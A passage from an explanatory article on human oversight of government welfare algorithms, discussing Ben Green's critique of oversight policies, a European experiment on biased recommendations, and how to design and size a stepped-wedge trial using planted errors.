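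Their report gives the people affected a larger role than either regulator does. Claimants would help decide whether to adopt an algorithm and how to oversee it, and the agency would pay them for their time. If the claimants' oversight body couldn't block an algorithm, it should at least be able to demand information. A claimant might well have told Tom's agency about family loans before anyone wrote the software.

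The authors expect the cost of oversight to offset some of the savings that agencies hope for.

### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks agencies should have this proof before they use an algorithm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency could avoid the restriction by adding a superficial human check. The others rely on human discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight.

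Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require. They choose badly when to depart from an algorithm and give too much weight to whatever it emphasises. The policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame frontline staff when it fails.

Green gives the example of a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

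Instead, Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If the algorithm leaves out something that must be considered, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. Tom's agency would have to add the field for family loans instead of relying on Tom to remember the phone call.

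Green's list of measures for researchers to evaluate includes requiring written justification and supervisor approval for overrides, the same rules that deter Tom. Green doesn't assume that making overrides easier would help. The list also includes asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well people correct biased recommendations. According to the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and lending, along with interviews and workshops. Some professionals saw recommendations from an AI system and others didn't. Of the two systems used, only one was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before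 fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

This supports Green's claim that adding a person doesn't make a biased algorithm safe. It also fits the evidence on targets, because people seem to do what they think their employer wants. If the employer's aims are the problem, a shorter override form won't solve it.

But the experiment is weaker evidence against overrides in cases like Dana's. Discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many recommendations, whereas Tom needs just one phone note to see that the £600 was a loan. The results suggest that agencies should check for bias in their overall figures and leave staff to catch errors that are visible in a single file.

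Another objection to Green's proposal is practical, since an agency can't know how its staff will behave until they use the algorithm. It can learn something by having them try it on closed cases, before any real claimant is affected. It can then collect better evidence while introducing the algorithm by randomly choosing which cases come with a score, as in the Colorado and Northampton trials. A reasonable version of Green's rule would allow a limited trial and require the agency to stop using the algorithm if the evidence was poor.

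Green's remaining objection is that some uses of algorithms would be unjust even if staff corrected every error. No trial could answer that objection, and the public has to settle it before anyone designs an override form.

### Introducing the change in random order

Suppose Tom's agency has 12 offices and wants to cut caseloads to 35 a day and ask for the same reasons whether staff accept or override a suspension. It probably can't change all 12 at once, so it can draw lots to decide the order. Three offices switch every two months:

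| Offices | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Old | New | New | New | New |
| 4 to 6 | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| 7 to 9 | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| 10 to 12 | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. In every two-month period, staff in all 12 offices also decide a few closed cases with planted errors. The agency then compares the share of errors caught under the old and new procedures.

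If the agency didn't draw lots, the keenest managers would go first, and their staff may already catch more errors. Keeping some offices on the old procedure lets the agency account for other changes during the ten months. If a software update in month 5 makes errors easier to spot, for example, catches will rise in every office, and the agency can avoid crediting the new procedure with that rise.

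The agency should also randomly assign test cases to each office in each period, so that an easy batch doesn't arrive just as the offices switch procedures. Nobody should see the same case twice. Each test case should come with the form and time limit that the office is using at the time.

This trial would measure the combined effect of the smaller caseload and the new form. To learn which one helped, the agency could give half the offices the form first and the other half the smaller caseload first. It would need more offices to get a clear answer, but it might find that the form, which is cheaper, produces most of the benefit.

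### How many planted errors the trial needs

If staff catch 10% of planted errors now and the agency hopes for 30%, a standard formula gives the number of errors it needs to plant under each procedure:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old catch rate and p₂ the new one. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none). With catch rates of 10% and 30%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59.

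Smaller improvements need many more test cases:

| Catch rate under the old procedure | Catch rate under the new procedure | Planted errors needed under each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |

These numbers assume that every test result is independent, but people in the same office share a manager, habits and training. Twenty results from one office therefore contain less information than 20 results from 20 offices. To allow for this in a simple comparison of two groups of offices, the agency multiplies the number of errors by

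1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of planted errors per office and ρ measures how alike results within an office are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different offices) to 1 (identical).

With 20 planted errors per office and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the agency needs about 115 errors in each group, or six offices. If ρ is 0.1, it needs about 171 errors, or nine offices. Planting more errors in each office can reduce the number of offices needed, but at a ρ of 0.1 each group needs at least six, however many errors are planted. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few offices, so it is sensible to add one or two to each group.

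The staged trial needs a separate power calculation, because each office works under both procedures and the agency has to allow for changes over time. With 12 offices, a ρ of 0.05 and six planted errors per office in each period, the usual formula gives a power of about 83%. The trial would need 360 planted errors, about three times the 118 in the simplest calculation.

If staff also receive four correct recommendations for every wrong one, the trial has 1,800 test cases. At 10 minutes each, these take 300 hours in total, or 25 hours per office over the ten months. In an office of eight caseworkers, that is about three hours each, and slightly more if they override often. The agency has to reduce caseworkers' normal caseload to make up for this time, because otherwise the trial will create the shortage of time it is meant to study.

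### What else to measure

A new procedure can help staff catch more of the algorithm's errors and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 5% of real cases. In 1,000 cases, staff who caught 30% of its errors instead of 10% would correct 10 more. But if they also rejected 4% of correct recommendations instead of 1%, they would make about 28 more wrong overrides. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the benefit disappears once the share of correct recommendations that staff reject rises by about one percentage point.

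The trial is too small to rule out a rise of that size. It has 720 correct recommendations under each procedure. If staff reject one or two in a hundred of these, the margin of error on the difference between the procedures is about 1.3 percentage points, and allowing for similarities within offices would widen it. Independent reviewers should therefore also read a sample of real overrides from before and after the change.

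Delays can be hard to see in an average. If staff override 2% of cases and each of those cases waits three weeks for a second opinion, the average case takes less than half a day longer. The agency should report the waiting time for overrides separately and state whether claimants received their money in the meantime.

The agency should look for disparities by comparing lenient and harsh overrides across groups of claimants. The 360 planted errors are too few to divide among several groups, so the agency will also need to use its real decisions, and reviewers will have to check whether the groups had similar cases. If staff override more suspensions for claimants who write fluent letters, the new procedure may correct more errors and still widen the gap between groups.

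Measurements of staff time should include the time that managers and second reviewers spend, as well as unpaid overtime. If caseworkers catch more errors only because they work late every evening, the improvement is unlikely to last.

The agency should also count answers that staff changed after seeing a recommendation. If open overrides rise by 50 a month and unexplained changes to answers fall by 50, staff may be correcting no more errors than before. They are probably now recording disagreements they used to hide, which still gives the people who maintain the algorithm more accurate data.

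Finally, the agency should repeat the planted-error test a year after the last office switches. The gains could fade if a budget cut pushed caseloads back to 40, as the gains from the antibiotic trial did after it ended.
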